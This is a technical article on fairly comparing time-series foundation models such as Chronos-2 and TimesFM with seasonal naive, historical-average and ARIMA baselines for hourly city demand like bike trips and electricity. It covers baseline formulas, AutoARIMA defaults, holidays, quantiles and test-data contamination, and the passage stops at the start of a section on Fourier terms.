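# Foundation models against ARIMA and seasonal naive forecasts of city demand: the evidence and how to compare fairly

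## City demand series and the forecasters compared

Bike-sharing operators, charging networks and energy utilities forecast demand so that bikes, power or heat are in place before people want them. Most of these forecasts look one hour to several days ahead. For decades they came from simple rules, such as repeating last week's figures, or from statistical models that an analyst fits to each series. The best known of these models is ARIMA. Since 2023 developers have also offered foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on many time series that can forecast a new one without further training. Researchers disagree about whether foundation models predict city demand better than the older methods, and part of the disagreement is about how to compare them fairly.

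### What the series look like

A city demand series is a sequence of counts or amounts recorded at regular intervals, usually every hour or half hour. Examples include bike trips starting at a station, taxi rides ordered in a district, kilowatt-hours drawn by chargers, and heat delivered to a neighbourhood. The area each series covers varies widely. *Do operators need deep learning to forecast shared-bike demand around metro stations?* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts bike trips within about 200 metres of each of 342 metro stations in Shanghai. *A multi-dimensional feature aggregation network for electric vehicle charging demand prediction* uses data from 247 zones of Shenzhen. The eight electricity series in *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (ChandraMohan, 2026) range from a single household in France to the whole Australian state of Victoria.

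Daily routines give nearly all of these series a 24-hour cycle, and the working week adds a 168-hour cycle. Demand patterns also vary by place. In Chicago's bike-sharing data for 2016, *Trend and seasonality estimation for point-process time series* (2026) describes a downtown station with one weekday peak at 6 pm and flat, low weekends, while demand at the station by the Shedd Aquarium is thirty times higher in summer than in winter. Public holidays break the weekly pattern. Demand on a Wednesday holiday often looks like a Sunday's, so a method that copies the previous Wednesday will miss the change. For New York in June 2019, *Micromobility Flow Prediction* (2025) found that rain had a stronger effect on hourly city-wide bike trips than wind or temperature, although temperature has a slower influence over the year.

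Some changes in demand follow no cycle. Daily bike events in the Shanghai data fell from 1.2 million on 12 December 2022 to 0.3 million on 24 December, as a wave of COVID-19 went through the city. During that drop, the previous week's figures were a very poor guide to the current week's. Published datasets are also often short. The main Shanghai data cover 20 days and the Shenzhen zones 30, so a method fitted to them has only about three or four weeks of data to learn the weekly cycle from and cannot learn the yearly one.

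In 41% of station-hours in the Shanghai data, nobody took a bike. The average station had 1.9 departures an hour, but the ten busiest each had more than 20 and a third of the stations averaged below 0.5. Operators record the trips people made, which can be fewer than the trips they wanted to make, so a zero can mean that nobody wanted a bike or that the stand was empty. Restocking can also affect the data. Graser (2025), in *Timeseries Foundation Models for Mobility*, forecast the number of bikes available at 120 stations in Vienna and suspected that irregular restocking was why earlier values from the same hour predicted them so badly.

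Adding stations together makes a series smoother. Take four invented stations that each average two departures between 8 and 9 on weekday mornings:

| Station | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Mean | Average distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 (60%) |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 (60%) |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 (60%) |
| D | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 (60%) |
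| All four | 5 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 2.4 (30%) |

Predicting the mean every morning gives an error of 60% of demand at a single station but 30% for the total, because busy mornings at some stations partly offset quiet ones at others. If the stations were alike and their demand varied independently, the relative error would shrink with the square root of their number, so it would be about 6% for a hundred stations. But demand at real stations partly rises and falls together. Rain, for example, lowers demand at all of them at once, and adding more stations to the total doesn't remove that part of the error.

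Percentage errors in electricity forecasts also fall as demand is aggregated. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) tested Chronos-2, a foundation model from Amazon, on British and Swiss grids. At times of high demand, its average percentage error was 16.1% for low-voltage feeders, 9.5% for substations and 4.5% for whole areas. A percentage error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level of aggregation.

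The benefit of extra data also depends on the level of aggregation. When Pang and colleagues gave their models metro ridership as well as past bike trips, errors fell by 1–3% at single stations but by 10–34% for the network total. Ridership is a good indicator of travel across the city, but at a small station random variation mostly hides that effect. Some researchers group stations to avoid this noise. *Contextual Data Integration for Bike-sharing Demand Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) merged stations in Lyon into zones of roughly 2,000 inhabitants, and then merged pairs of zones, because the data on trips between stations were too sparse. However, a crew deciding which station to refill still needs forecasts for individual stations.

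### The vocabulary of a forecast

Suppose that at 6 pm on Thursday an operator forecasts bike departures for the coming days. That time is the forecast origin, and the forecast may use only data up to then. The horizon is the time from the origin to the hour being forecast, so it is one hour for 7 pm on Thursday and 39 hours for 9 am on Saturday. It is easy to use later data by accident. Repeating the count from 24 hours earlier is a valid way to forecast 7 pm on Thursday, but for 9 am on Saturday it would require Friday morning's count, which does not exist yet.

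The context is the past values that a model receives. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues (2026), in *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting*, supplied one week, which is 168 values for hourly data and 2,016 for five-minute data. ChandraMohan supplied up to 2,048 hours, about twelve weeks. A covariate is another variable that may help the forecast, such as temperature or a holiday marker. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, distinguish covariates whose future values are known, such as calendar variables, from those observed only in the past. Tomorrow's temperature is unknown, but a weather forecast issued before the origin can replace it.

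A point forecast is a single number for each hour. A quantile forecast is a value that demand should stay at or below with a stated probability. If the 0.9 quantile is 12 departures, the operator should need more than 12 bikes in only one hour out of ten. Chronos-2 produces 21 quantiles for every hour, from 0.01 to 0.99, and testers usually take the middle one, the median, as its point forecast. At quiet stations, the median can be of little use for deciding how many bikes to stock. If departures occur at random at an average rate of one every two hours, about 61% of hours have none, so the median is 0 while the 0.9 quantile is 1.

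Researchers test a forecasting method with a backtest, in which the method forecasts past periods as if they hadn't happened yet. In a rolling-origin backtest, they repeat this from successive starting points, called origins. ChandraMohan moved the origin forward an hour at a time, which gave 840 origins in each complete six-week test period, while Graser rolled through the last ten days of each dataset.

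### Two rules of thumb, ARIMA and the foundation models

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier. In the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, the forecast for next Wednesday "would be our observation from last Wednesday". The method keeps the daily and weekly shape of the series, but it also repeats the effects of one-off events, so one rainy Tuesday lowers the forecast for the next Tuesday.

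The historical average forecasts demand as the mean of past values for the same hour, usually on the same weekday. Averaging reduces the effect of unusual days, such as a rainy Tuesday, but it makes the forecast slow to adapt when demand changes. In Shanghai in December 2022, a mean over earlier weeks would have stayed far too high for as long as the decline lasted. The mean must use only the same hour because averaging over all hours removes the daily cycle, which makes the forecast too low at the peaks and too high at night.

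ARIMA is a statistical model that predicts a series from its past values, the differences between them and the model's own past errors. An analyst fits it to one series at a time, and can choose its form by hand or leave that to software known as AutoARIMA. Unlike a weekly average, ARIMA can respond to the last few hours, so an unusually busy afternoon raises its forecast for the early evening.

A foundation model replaces the fitting with pretraining. Its developer trains one network on a large collection of series. The user then gives the network past values from a new series and gets a forecast without retraining it, which forecasters call zero-shot use. Most of the collections consist largely of real data, but *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) lists one model pretrained only on artificial series and another pretrained on photographs.

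Foundation models appeal to a city mainly because they save labour. Arrivals and departures at Shanghai's 342 stations make 684 series, and with ARIMA each one needs its own fit, occasional checks and a refit when habits change. A single foundation model can forecast them all. Ansari and colleagues report that Chronos-2 forecasts about 300 series a second on one mid-range graphics processor, so the full Shanghai set would take a few seconds. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues add that zero-shot models suit a new mobility service or transit line, which has little history to fit a model to.

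Foundation models are not always faster. In *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026), networks trained on each dataset took under 100 milliseconds to forecast all its series, while Chronos-2 took up to 21 seconds. The difference is irrelevant for a forecast made once a day but may matter for one that an operator updates continuously. Seasonal naive needs no training, hardly any computing and no analyst. Convenience is therefore a reason to choose a foundation model over fitting 684 ARIMA models, but only better forecasts can justify choosing one over seasonal naive.

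### From TimeGPT to Timestral

The San Francisco company Nixtla introduced TimeGPT in October 2023. *TimeGPT-1* (Garza, Challu and Mergenthaler-Canseco, 2023) presented it as the first foundation model for time series and reported training it on over 100 billion data points from finance, weather, energy, web traffic and other fields. The preprint on Google's TimesFM, *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023), appeared the same month and was revised in April 2024. Das, Kong and colleagues trained TimesFM on a similar amount of data, mostly hourly counts of visits to Wikipedia pages. It had 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than the language models of the time.

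Amazon followed in March 2024 with Chronos, a group of models with 20 to 710 million parameters. *Chronos* (2024) compared them with older methods on 42 datasets and found that their zero-shot forecasts were comparable to, and occasionally better than, those of methods trained on the data being forecast.

TimesFM and the first Chronos models forecast each series from its own history alone. This limits their use for city demand, because they cannot take in holiday calendars, weather forecasts or demand at nearby stations. Chronos-2, from October 2025, removed this limit by accepting groups of related series and covariates, including covariates with known future values. Google Research's announcement *TimesFM-3*, dated 31 August 2026, also describes a model that forecasts several series together.

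By then IBM, Datadog and several smaller firms had also released models. On 15 October 2026 the French company Mistral released Timestral in four sizes, from 5 to 209 million parameters. According to Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026), the largest ranks first on the three main public benchmarks. It also runs without a graphics processor. On an ordinary server, it takes 140 milliseconds to forecast one day ahead from three weeks of quarter-hourly data, and the smallest version takes 10.

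### Why the question is disputed

Developers usually report their results as improvements over seasonal naive, and the improvements are large. In the comparison accompanying The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026), TimesFM-3's error is about a third lower than seasonal naive's on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark that mixes many kinds of series.

The relevance of such a figure to city demand depends partly on which seasonal naive forecast the developer chose. ChandraMohan compared the same forecasts from two Chronos models with different simple methods. One day ahead, Chronos-2 had a median gain of 39.0% over repeating last week's values. The gain fell to 23.4% against whichever of four simple rules had done best in an earlier trial period, though Chronos-2 was still clearly better in 24 of 30 cases. A week ahead, the same change reduced its clear wins from 18 to 15.

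Comparisons often leave out stronger statistical baselines altogether. Garza and colleagues omitted ARIMA because it took too long to compute, and they acknowledged that forecasters disagreed about whether deep learning helps at all. Pang and colleagues give the sceptics some support, because they found that a carefully tuned statistical method was as accurate at station level on the Shanghai data as the best of three deep learning models. That result is a reason to insist on a good baseline, but it doesn't show how a foundation model would have compared, since none of the three was one.

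The other doubt is whether the models have already seen the test data. Public datasets are used both to train and to test these models, and Das and colleagues included two widely used collections, of hourly electricity use and road traffic, in the training data of TimesFM. Graser tested TimeGPT on New York bike data from 2014 that many earlier studies had used, and warned that the model might have been trained on it. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) points out that even when the test series is left out of the training data, information can leak through a related series, such as one from another sensor that recorded the same weather on the same days. Only data recorded after a model's release is certain to be new to it, and such data may differ from older data in other ways. There is also little of it for the latest models. By early December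 2026, Timestral had been out for seven weeks, all of them in autumn.

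## Seasonal naive and historical average baselines

Two testers who both report a gain over "seasonal naive" may have used different baseline forecasts. Historical averages vary even more. The differences come from a few settings, which are easiest to see in the formulas.

### The formulas

Let $y_t$ be the demand in hour $t$, and let $\hat{y}_{t+h|t}$ be the forecast made at origin $t$ for $h$ hours ahead. The last-value forecast repeats the latest observation at every horizon:

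$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = y_t$$

Researchers also call it the naive, persistence or last-observation forecast. Seasonal naive goes back to the same point in an earlier season. If a season lasts $m$ hours,

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = y_{t+h-m(k+1)}, \qquad k = \left\lfloor \frac{h-1}{m} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For horizons up to $m$, $k$ is zero and the forecast is the value from $m$ hours before the target. For longer horizons the formula steps back further, a whole season at a time, until it reaches an hour that the operator has already observed. Take the operator who forecasts 9 am on Saturday at 6 pm on Thursday, 39 hours ahead. With $m = 24$, $k$ is 1 and the forecast is the count from 9 am on Thursday. With $m = 168$, it is the count from 9 am last Saturday. A week-ahead forecast with $m = 24$ copies the last 24 hours onto all seven days, so a forecast made late on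 Sunday night predicts seven Sundays in a row.

The historical average by hour and weekday takes the mean of the same hour over $n$ past weeks:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_{t+h-168(k+j)}, \qquad k = \left\lfloor \frac{h-1}{168} \right\rfloor$$

With $n = 1$ it is the weekly version of seasonal naive.

All three formulas assume that data are available immediately, which is not always true. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) uses a 48-hour lag for its seasonal naive forecast of electricity load because the operator makes the forecast at 2 pm, when some of the values from 24 hours before the target hours do not exist yet.

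### A day or a week

Suppose the target is bike departures at 08:00 on Monday. The value at 08:00 on Sunday was 90, last Monday's was 400, and the outcome is 410. The 24-hour version of seasonal naive errs by 320 and the weekly version by 10. Now suppose a foundation model forecasts 380, an error of 30:

| Baseline | Forecast | Error | Model's error compared with the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
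| Seasonal naive, 24 hours | 90 | 320 | 91% smaller |
| Seasonal naive, 168 hours | 400 | 10 | three times as large |

The model looks excellent in one row and poor in the other, with the same forecast in both.

Monday morning is the worst case for the 24-hour version. From Tuesday to Friday, yesterday was a working day too, and yesterday's value carries newer information about a cold spell or a school holiday than last week's does. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) therefore lists a weekday hybrid beside the two plain versions: last week's value for Saturday, Sunday and Monday, and yesterday's for the other days. It still recommends the weekly version as the standard reference, because it is simpler than the hybrid and, unlike yesterday's value, captures the weekly cycle. *Hybrid Modelling Approaches for Forecasting Energy Spot Prices in EPEC market* (2020) has another rule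 for Mondays, the mean of last Friday and last Monday. ChandraMohan also tried a blend,

$$\hat{y}^{\text{blend}} = \alpha\,\hat{y}^{\text{daily}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{y}^{\text{weekly}}$$

and chose $\alpha$, in steps of 0.05, to minimise the error over a six-week validation period before the test.

In one zone of the Moroccan city of Tetouan, Chronos-2's error was 43.2% below that of the weekly seasonal naive forecast, but only 13.8% below that of the simple rule that did best in validation. Choosing a rule on six weeks of validation data can also mislead. In a neighbouring zone, the rule chosen this way had a mean test error of 865.8, against 814.0 for plain weekly repetition. It is safer to report both plain versions of the seasonal naive forecast as well, as Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2026) do for a university building in Delft in *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation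 Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting*.

For an operator who already repeats last week's figures, whether any foundation model is worth switching to depends directly on the reference. The choice of reference doesn't affect how the foundation models rank against each other. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* points out that changing the reference changes the number by which every model's error is divided, but leaves their order the same.

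Testers often don't choose the seasonal period deliberately. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, derives it from the data frequency. Such a rule gives every hourly series the same period, however strong its weekly cycle. *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial series, uses a period of 1 for daily electricity data, which turns seasonal naive into the last-value forecast, so Sunday's total becomes the forecast for Monday. For daily totals of city demand, the period should normally be 7. An older release of sktime, a Python forecasting library, also defaulted to 1, so a tester who forgot to set the period got a last-value forecast labelled as seasonal naive.

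Historical averages can be similarly weak baselines. For taxi and bike trips, *Learning from Multiple Cities* (2019) averaged all past values from the same hour, regardless of the day of the week. If demand at 08:00 is 400 on working days and 90 at weekends, that average is about 311. It would miss the Monday outcome of 410 by 99 and a typical Sunday by 221. A model can beat this baseline just by accounting for the day of the week.

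### One hour ahead

Seasonal naive and the historical average are both weak at short horizons because neither uses the latest hours. Suppose average demand is 300 at 07:00 and 400 at 08:00, but on a rainy Monday the 07:00 value is 240, which is 60 below average. The historical average forecast for 08:00 is still 400. The last-value forecast is 240, which reflects the rain but misses the normal morning rise. A better forecast starts from the average and carries over part of the shortfall. If 80% of a shortfall usually persists into the next hour, this forecast is $400 - 0.8 \times 60 = 352$. If actual demand at 08:00 is 345, the average errs by 55, the last value by 105 and the corrected average by 7.

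The last value is a stronger baseline when demand changes little between the last observation and the target, as at midday or in data recorded every five minutes. It becomes less accurate as the target moves to another part of the day. For the number of occupied chargers in Shenzhen, Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues report that its mean error doubled as the forecast horizon grew from 3 to 12 hours. At 24 hours, it gives the same forecast as 24-hour seasonal naive.

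Rodrigues (2022), in *On the importance of stationarity, strong baselines and benchmarks*, turned the corrected average into a standard baseline for transport data. The method has four steps:

1. For each location, compute the average weekly pattern from the training data, counting holidays as Sundays. Call its value for hour $t$ $a_t$.
2. Subtract the pattern from the observations. The residual $r_t = y_t - a_t$ is the amount by which demand was above or below normal.
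3. Fit a linear regression that predicts each residual from the $p$ residuals before it: $\hat{r}_t = c + b_1 r_{t-1} + \dots + b_p r_{t-p}$.
4. Forecast the next residual and add the pattern back: $\hat{y}_t = a_t + \hat{r}_t$.

For one set of Californian traffic speeds, Rodrigues used $p = 12$, which is one hour of five-minute data. Dividing the residuals by their usual spread at that time of the week brought no significant improvement. The method takes seconds to compute. Across nine public datasets, its accuracy was close to that of deep learning models built for the purpose, and it was more accurate on several. While reproducing eight earlier publications, Rodrigues noticed that some baselines labelled "historical average" were only the mean of the last few observations, which has no weekly pattern.

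To forecast further ahead, an analyst can feed each predicted residual back into the regression or fit a separate regression for each horizon. Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, fitted separate regressions for road traffic, using the last twelve values and a time-of-day profile. These carefully specified linear models considerably narrowed neural networks' apparent lead.

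The correction shrinks as the forecast horizon lengthens. If 80% of a shortfall persists each hour, the 60 missing trips become 48 after one hour, 31 after three, 16 after six and almost none after a day. In Rodrigues's hourly bike data from New York, the corrected average had a mean error 15% lower than the plain average's at one hour but only 7% lower at three. On half-hourly New York data, the correction reduced large errors but raised the mean absolute error very slightly, which can happen because ordinary regression minimises squared errors.

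### How many weeks to average, and when to update

The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* says that seasonal naive is the best possible forecast when each value equals the one a season earlier plus random noise. Every change is then permanent. If demand instead varies around a fixed level, last week's deviation is only noise, and averaging past weeks removes most of it. Real demand has both permanent changes and temporary deviations.

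Suppose that demand at a given hour varies randomly from week to week with a standard deviation of 40 trips, and also grows by 10 trips a week. An average of $n$ weeks then has a random error of $40\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$ and lags behind the growth by $10(n+1)/2$:

| Weeks averaged | Random error | Lag | Combined (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 10 | 57 |
| 4 | 45 | 25 | 51 |
| 8 | 42 | 45 | 62 |

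Averaging four weeks was more accurate here than using one or eight. Without growth, eight weeks would be slightly better than four, and with faster growth, last week alone would be best. The number can be chosen on a validation period, but four weeks is a reasonable default. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) averages the same weekday over the last four weeks.

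A tester must also decide whether to update the historical average as the test proceeds. Rodrigues computed it once, from the data before the test, and did not update it. For the half-hourly New York bike data, the average used 77 days from April to mid-June, and the test covered the next 14 days. By the middle of the test, the mean age of the data in the average was more than six weeks, in a season when the weather is changing. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues reused these fixed averages in their comparison with Chronos-2, which received the latest week of data at every forecast origin. Part of Chronos-2's advantage over the historical average may therefore come from fresher data. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* argues that a realistic test re-estimates a model whenever new data arrive, which is daily in a day-ahead market. Recomputing an average takes very little computing time.

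Rescaling the rolling average helps when the level of demand shifts quickly. If the past seven days brought 84% of the trips that the average pattern implies, an analyst can multiply the pattern by 0.84, so a forecast of 400 trips becomes 336. For a new service that is gaining users, Rodrigues suggests removing the trend first, or modelling the change from the same hour last week instead of the level.

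### Holidays

A holiday causes two errors in the weekly version of seasonal naive. If a holiday Monday brings 100 departures instead of 400, the forecast is 300 too high that day and about 300 too low a week later. In a four-week average, the same holiday lowers the forecast by 75 on each of the next four Mondays. Rodrigues's rule of counting holidays as Sundays addresses both problems, since the holiday gets a Sunday forecast and stays out of the Monday average. The equivalent for seasonal naive is to use the previous Sunday's value for the holiday and the last ordinary Monday's value for the Monday after it.

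The rule suits single public holidays better than long closures. Vasulkar and colleagues warn that a forecast can be accurate on routine teaching days and still overstate consumption when the building is closed. They score workdays, weekends and holidays separately. If a foundation model receives a holiday marker, its baselines should use the same calendar.

### Quantiles from past errors

Simple methods can also produce quantile forecasts. The analyst runs the method over past weeks, collects its errors at the same horizon and adds their quantiles to the new forecast. If the weekly forecast for working days at 08:00 was too low by more than 45 in one case out of ten, a forecast of 400 has a 0.9 quantile of 445. *IND-Eval* also derives its baseline quantiles from past errors, but makes the intervals symmetric, so the 0.9 quantile is the upper end of an 80% interval. Symmetric intervals fit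 badly at quiet stations, where the lower end can fall below zero while demand in busy hours lies far above the median.

Too little history makes the prediction intervals too narrow. Kaas and colleagues use the lowest and highest of the last four weeks as the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. But if five weeks differ only by chance, the fifth is the highest with a probability of one in five, not the one in twenty that a 0.95 quantile implies. The interval would then cover about 60% of outcomes instead of 90%, and a foundation model could beat it on coverage without being especially good. The extremes would match those quantiles only with 19 weeks of history, though pooling the errors of similar hours reduces the number of weeks needed.

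Intervals can also be too wide. The usual formula for the last-value forecast treats demand as a random walk, so uncertainty grows with the square root of the horizon and is 2.6 times as large after seven days as after one. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), the last-value forecast had about the same point error as seasonal naive at every horizon. Its probabilistic score was also about the same at the shortest horizon but 42% worse at the longest, because its intervals kept widening. Computing the intervals from errors collected separately for each horizon avoids this.

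### Which baselines to run

For hourly city demand, a comparison should include at least these:

- **One to three hours ahead:** the last value, the weekly version of seasonal naive, and the historical average with a regression on recent residuals.
- **Four to 23 hours ahead:** both versions of seasonal naive, a rolling four-week average, and the same average with the residual correction.
- **One to two days ahead:** both versions of seasonal naive, the weekday hybrid or a blend, and the rolling average.
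- **Three to seven days ahead or more:** the weekly version of seasonal naive and the rolling average, with and without rescaling to the latest week's level.

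## ARIMA and other fitted statistical baselines

Rodrigues's corrected average is close to an ARIMA model because it starts from a weekly pattern and carries part of the latest deviation forward. ARIMA does this with more general components, which an analyst or software must choose. On hourly data, a bad choice can make ARIMA less accurate than repeating last week's values, so beating such an ARIMA is weak evidence that a foundation model forecasts well.

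### The parts of an ARIMA model

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. The autoregressive part predicts each value from the values just before it. With one past value, the model is

$$y_t = c + \phi\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error, the part of demand in hour $t$ that the model did not predict. If $\phi$ is 0.7, 70% of a deviation from the average persists into the next hour. The moving-average part adds a share of the previous error, $\theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with rolling averages.

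"Integrated" refers to differencing. If the level of demand drifts, the analyst models the change from the previous hour, $y_t - y_{t-1}$, instead of demand itself. A seasonal difference, $y_t - y_{t-m}$, subtracts the value from one season earlier and so removes a repeating pattern. Seasonal terms can also use past values and errors from whole seasons back. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, write the full model as

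$$\Phi(B^m)\,\phi(B)\,(1-B^m)^D(1-B)^d\,y_t = c + \Theta(B^m)\,\theta(B)\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $B$ shifts a series back by one step, so $By_t = y_{t-1}$. The polynomials $\phi$ and $\theta$ hold the coefficients of $p$ past values and $q$ past errors, and $\Phi$ and $\Theta$ hold those of $P$ and $Q$ seasonal ones. The numbers of ordinary and seasonal differences are $d$ and $D$. Forecasters abbreviate all this to ARIMA$(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)_m$.

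A small forecast shows how the parts combine. Take ARIMA$(1,0,1)(0,1,0)_{168}$, which has a weekly difference, one past value and one past error. Write $w_t = y_t - y_{t-168}$ for the change from last week, and suppose that fitting gives

$$w_t = 0.7\,w_{t-1} + 0.2\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

On a rainy Monday the 07:00 count is 240, against 300 a week earlier, so $w$ is −60. The model had forecast 250, so its latest error is −10. The predicted change from last Monday at 08:00 is $0.7 \times (-60) + 0.2 \times (-10) = -44$. Last Monday's 08:00 count was 400, so the forecast is 356. The 09:00 forecast depends on the 08:00 error, which is still unknown and has an expected value of zero. Only the first term remains, and the predicted change is $0.7 \times (-44) \approx -31$. If last Monday's 09:00 count was 350, the forecast is 319.

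Like Rodrigues's correction, this correction is almost zero a day ahead, so the ARIMA gives practically the same forecast as the weekly version of seasonal naive. To do better a day ahead, it needs a seasonal error term. For example, if the model is $y_t - y_{t-168} = \varepsilon_t - 0.7\,\varepsilon_{t-168}$, its forecast is 0.3 times the value at the same hour last week plus 0.7 times the forecast for that hour. This is an average over past weeks with weights of 30%, 21%, 15% and so on. Beyond a few hours, ARIMA's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how it models seasonality.

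### How AutoARIMA chooses

Hyndman and Khandakar wrote their algorithm for businesses with a thousand or more series and nobody trained to model them. It works in this order:

1. **Seasonal differencing.** A test checks whether the seasonal pattern changes enough over time to justify a seasonal difference. If so, $D$ is 1, otherwise 0.
2. **Ordinary differencing.** The KPSS test, which starts from the assumption that the series needs no differencing, runs on the result. If it rejects that assumption, the algorithm takes a difference and tests again.
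3. **Starting models.** The algorithm fits four models, from one with no past values or errors up to ARIMA$(2,d,2)(1,D,1)_m$, and keeps the one with the best score.
4. **Neighbours.** It changes one or two of the orders by 1, or adds or drops the constant. Whenever a variant scores better, the search continues from there. It stops when no neighbour improves the score.

The tests in the first two steps are needed to choose the level of differencing. The score measures fit to the differenced data, so scores at different levels of differencing are not comparable. Hyndman and Khandakar prefer to difference as little as possible, since too much differencing makes forecasts worse and widens the prediction intervals.

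The score is an information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Hyndman and Khandakar describe the AIC. Current software usually takes the AICc, a version corrected for short series:

$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2K + \frac{2K(K+1)}{n-K-1}$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, $K$ the number of estimated parameters and $n$ the number of observations. With 1,000 observations, a fifth parameter must raise $\log L$ by about 1 to earn its place. With 24 observations it must raise it by about 1.6, so short series get simpler models.

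To compare AutoARIMA with foundation models, researchers now usually run it in StatsForecast, Nixtla's Python library. Other libraries wrap StatsForecast and list its defaults in their documentation. The limits below appear in the documentation for ETNA's *StatsForecastAutoARIMAModel*, and the search settings appear in the documentation for sktime and aeon, two other Python libraries.

| Setting | Default |
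|---|---|
| Seasonal period $m$ | 1, meaning no season |
| $p$ and $q$ | up to 5 each, starting from 2 |
| $P$ and $Q$ | up to 2 each, starting from 1 |
| $d$ and $D$ | up to 2 and up to 1 |
| Choice of $d$ | KPSS test |
| Choice of $D$ | strength of the seasonal pattern |
| Score | AICc |
| Search | stepwise, at most 94 models |

There is also a cap of 5 on the sum of $p$, $q$, $P$ and $Q$. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, describe it as part of the default stepwise search, but according to sktime it applies only when that search is off. The example in Nixtla's *AutoARIMA Model* supports sktime's account, since the selected model is ARIMA$(4,0,3)(0,1,1)_{12}$, in which these four orders add up to 8.

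### How the defaults fail on hourly data

The user has to supply the seasonal period, because AutoARIMA does not estimate it. If it is missing, the fitted model has no seasonal terms and relies on only the last few hours of data. A forecast for Friday made at 6 pm on Thursday then drifts from the evening peak towards the overall mean, or stays near the latest value if AutoARIMA has differenced the series. At best, the forecast follows a couple of smooth waves that fade with the horizon. It cannot reproduce an empty street at 3 am and a full one at 8 am, so both versions of seasonal naive will normally beat it a day ahead.

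A period of 24 gives the model a daily cycle but no weekly one. Even with every order at its maximum, the model directly uses values from at most 79 hours back (5 ordinary steps, 48 seasonal and 26 from differencing), so a forecast made on Sunday evening can't directly use data from the previous Monday. Including past errors extends this range slightly, but doesn't identify the next day as a working day.

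Setting the period to 168 covers both cycles, because a week is exactly seven days, but fitting then takes far more computation. The usual method tracks at least one full season of values and updates a square table of their uncertainties at every observed hour. For a weekly season, that table has 49 times as many entries as for a daily one. Nixtla's timings on the M4 competition data suggest that even a daily cycle slows the process considerably. The run on hourly data took roughly 90 times as long per series as the run on daily data, although the hourly series were less than half as long on average. The seasonal terms are the likely reason, since M4's convention treats daily data as having no season.

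A weekly period also needs a long history. In the 20-day Shanghai bike data, weekly differencing uses up the first seven days and leaves one or two observations for each hour of the week. With so few cycles, software may select a model without a seasonal component. In simulated monthly series with only two yearly cycles, Ebrahim and colleagues found that AutoARIMA never chose a seasonal model. Testers sometimes shorten the history to save time. For fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues gave the statistical models the last 1,000 values, while Chronos-2 could use up to 8,192. In hourly data, that is six weeks versus eleven months. They also capped the seasonal period at 200 steps, so the statistical models could not use the correct daily cycle in five-minute data, which has 288 steps per day.

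Shortcuts in the model search are less visible. AutoGluon, Amazon's machine-learning library, by default ranks candidate models using a quicker, rougher fit. This is reasonable for long series, but it means "AutoARIMA" in AutoGluon and in StatsForecast can pick different models from the same data. Results differ more between separate implementations. On M4's daily series, Nixtla reports a MASE of 3.26 for its own version and 4.46 for the R original. (MASE is the mean absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast on the past data.) The gap can be even larger for exponential smoothing. On one set of simulated seasonal series, Ebrahim and colleagues measured a MASE of 2.41 with StatsForecast and 1.04 with R, and traced the difference to StatsForecast's optimiser.

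Some ARIMA fits fail or run out of time. StatsForecast lets the user name a fallback model for such cases, so if a paper doesn't mention one, its ARIMA results may include forecasts from another model. Shchur and colleagues state that they give a failed method seasonal naive's score. Their statistical ensemble failed on 11 of 100 tasks. It reduced MASE against seasonal naive by 15.7% on average, or by about 17.5% without the failed tasks. The failures therefore had little effect in that benchmark, but they could matter a great deal in a test on a handful of cities.

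Like a historical average, ARIMA is at a disadvantage in a rolling-origin backtest if the tester doesn't give it the newest observations at every origin. Hyndman and Khandakar's package can apply a fitted model to new data without estimating it again, which removes most of this disadvantage with little computation. Re-estimating the coefficients matters when habits change, but doing it at every origin takes a lot of computation. With 840 origins, as in ChandraMohan's tests, Shanghai's 684 series would need about 575,000 fits, or ten days of computing at the speed of the fev-bench ensemble. Refitting once a week and updating the data every hour would take about an hour and a half, plus the time to produce the forecasts.

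### Models for two cycles

The cheapest remedy describes the cycles with sine and cosine waves, known as Fourier terms, and leaves the rest to a non-seasonal ARIMA:

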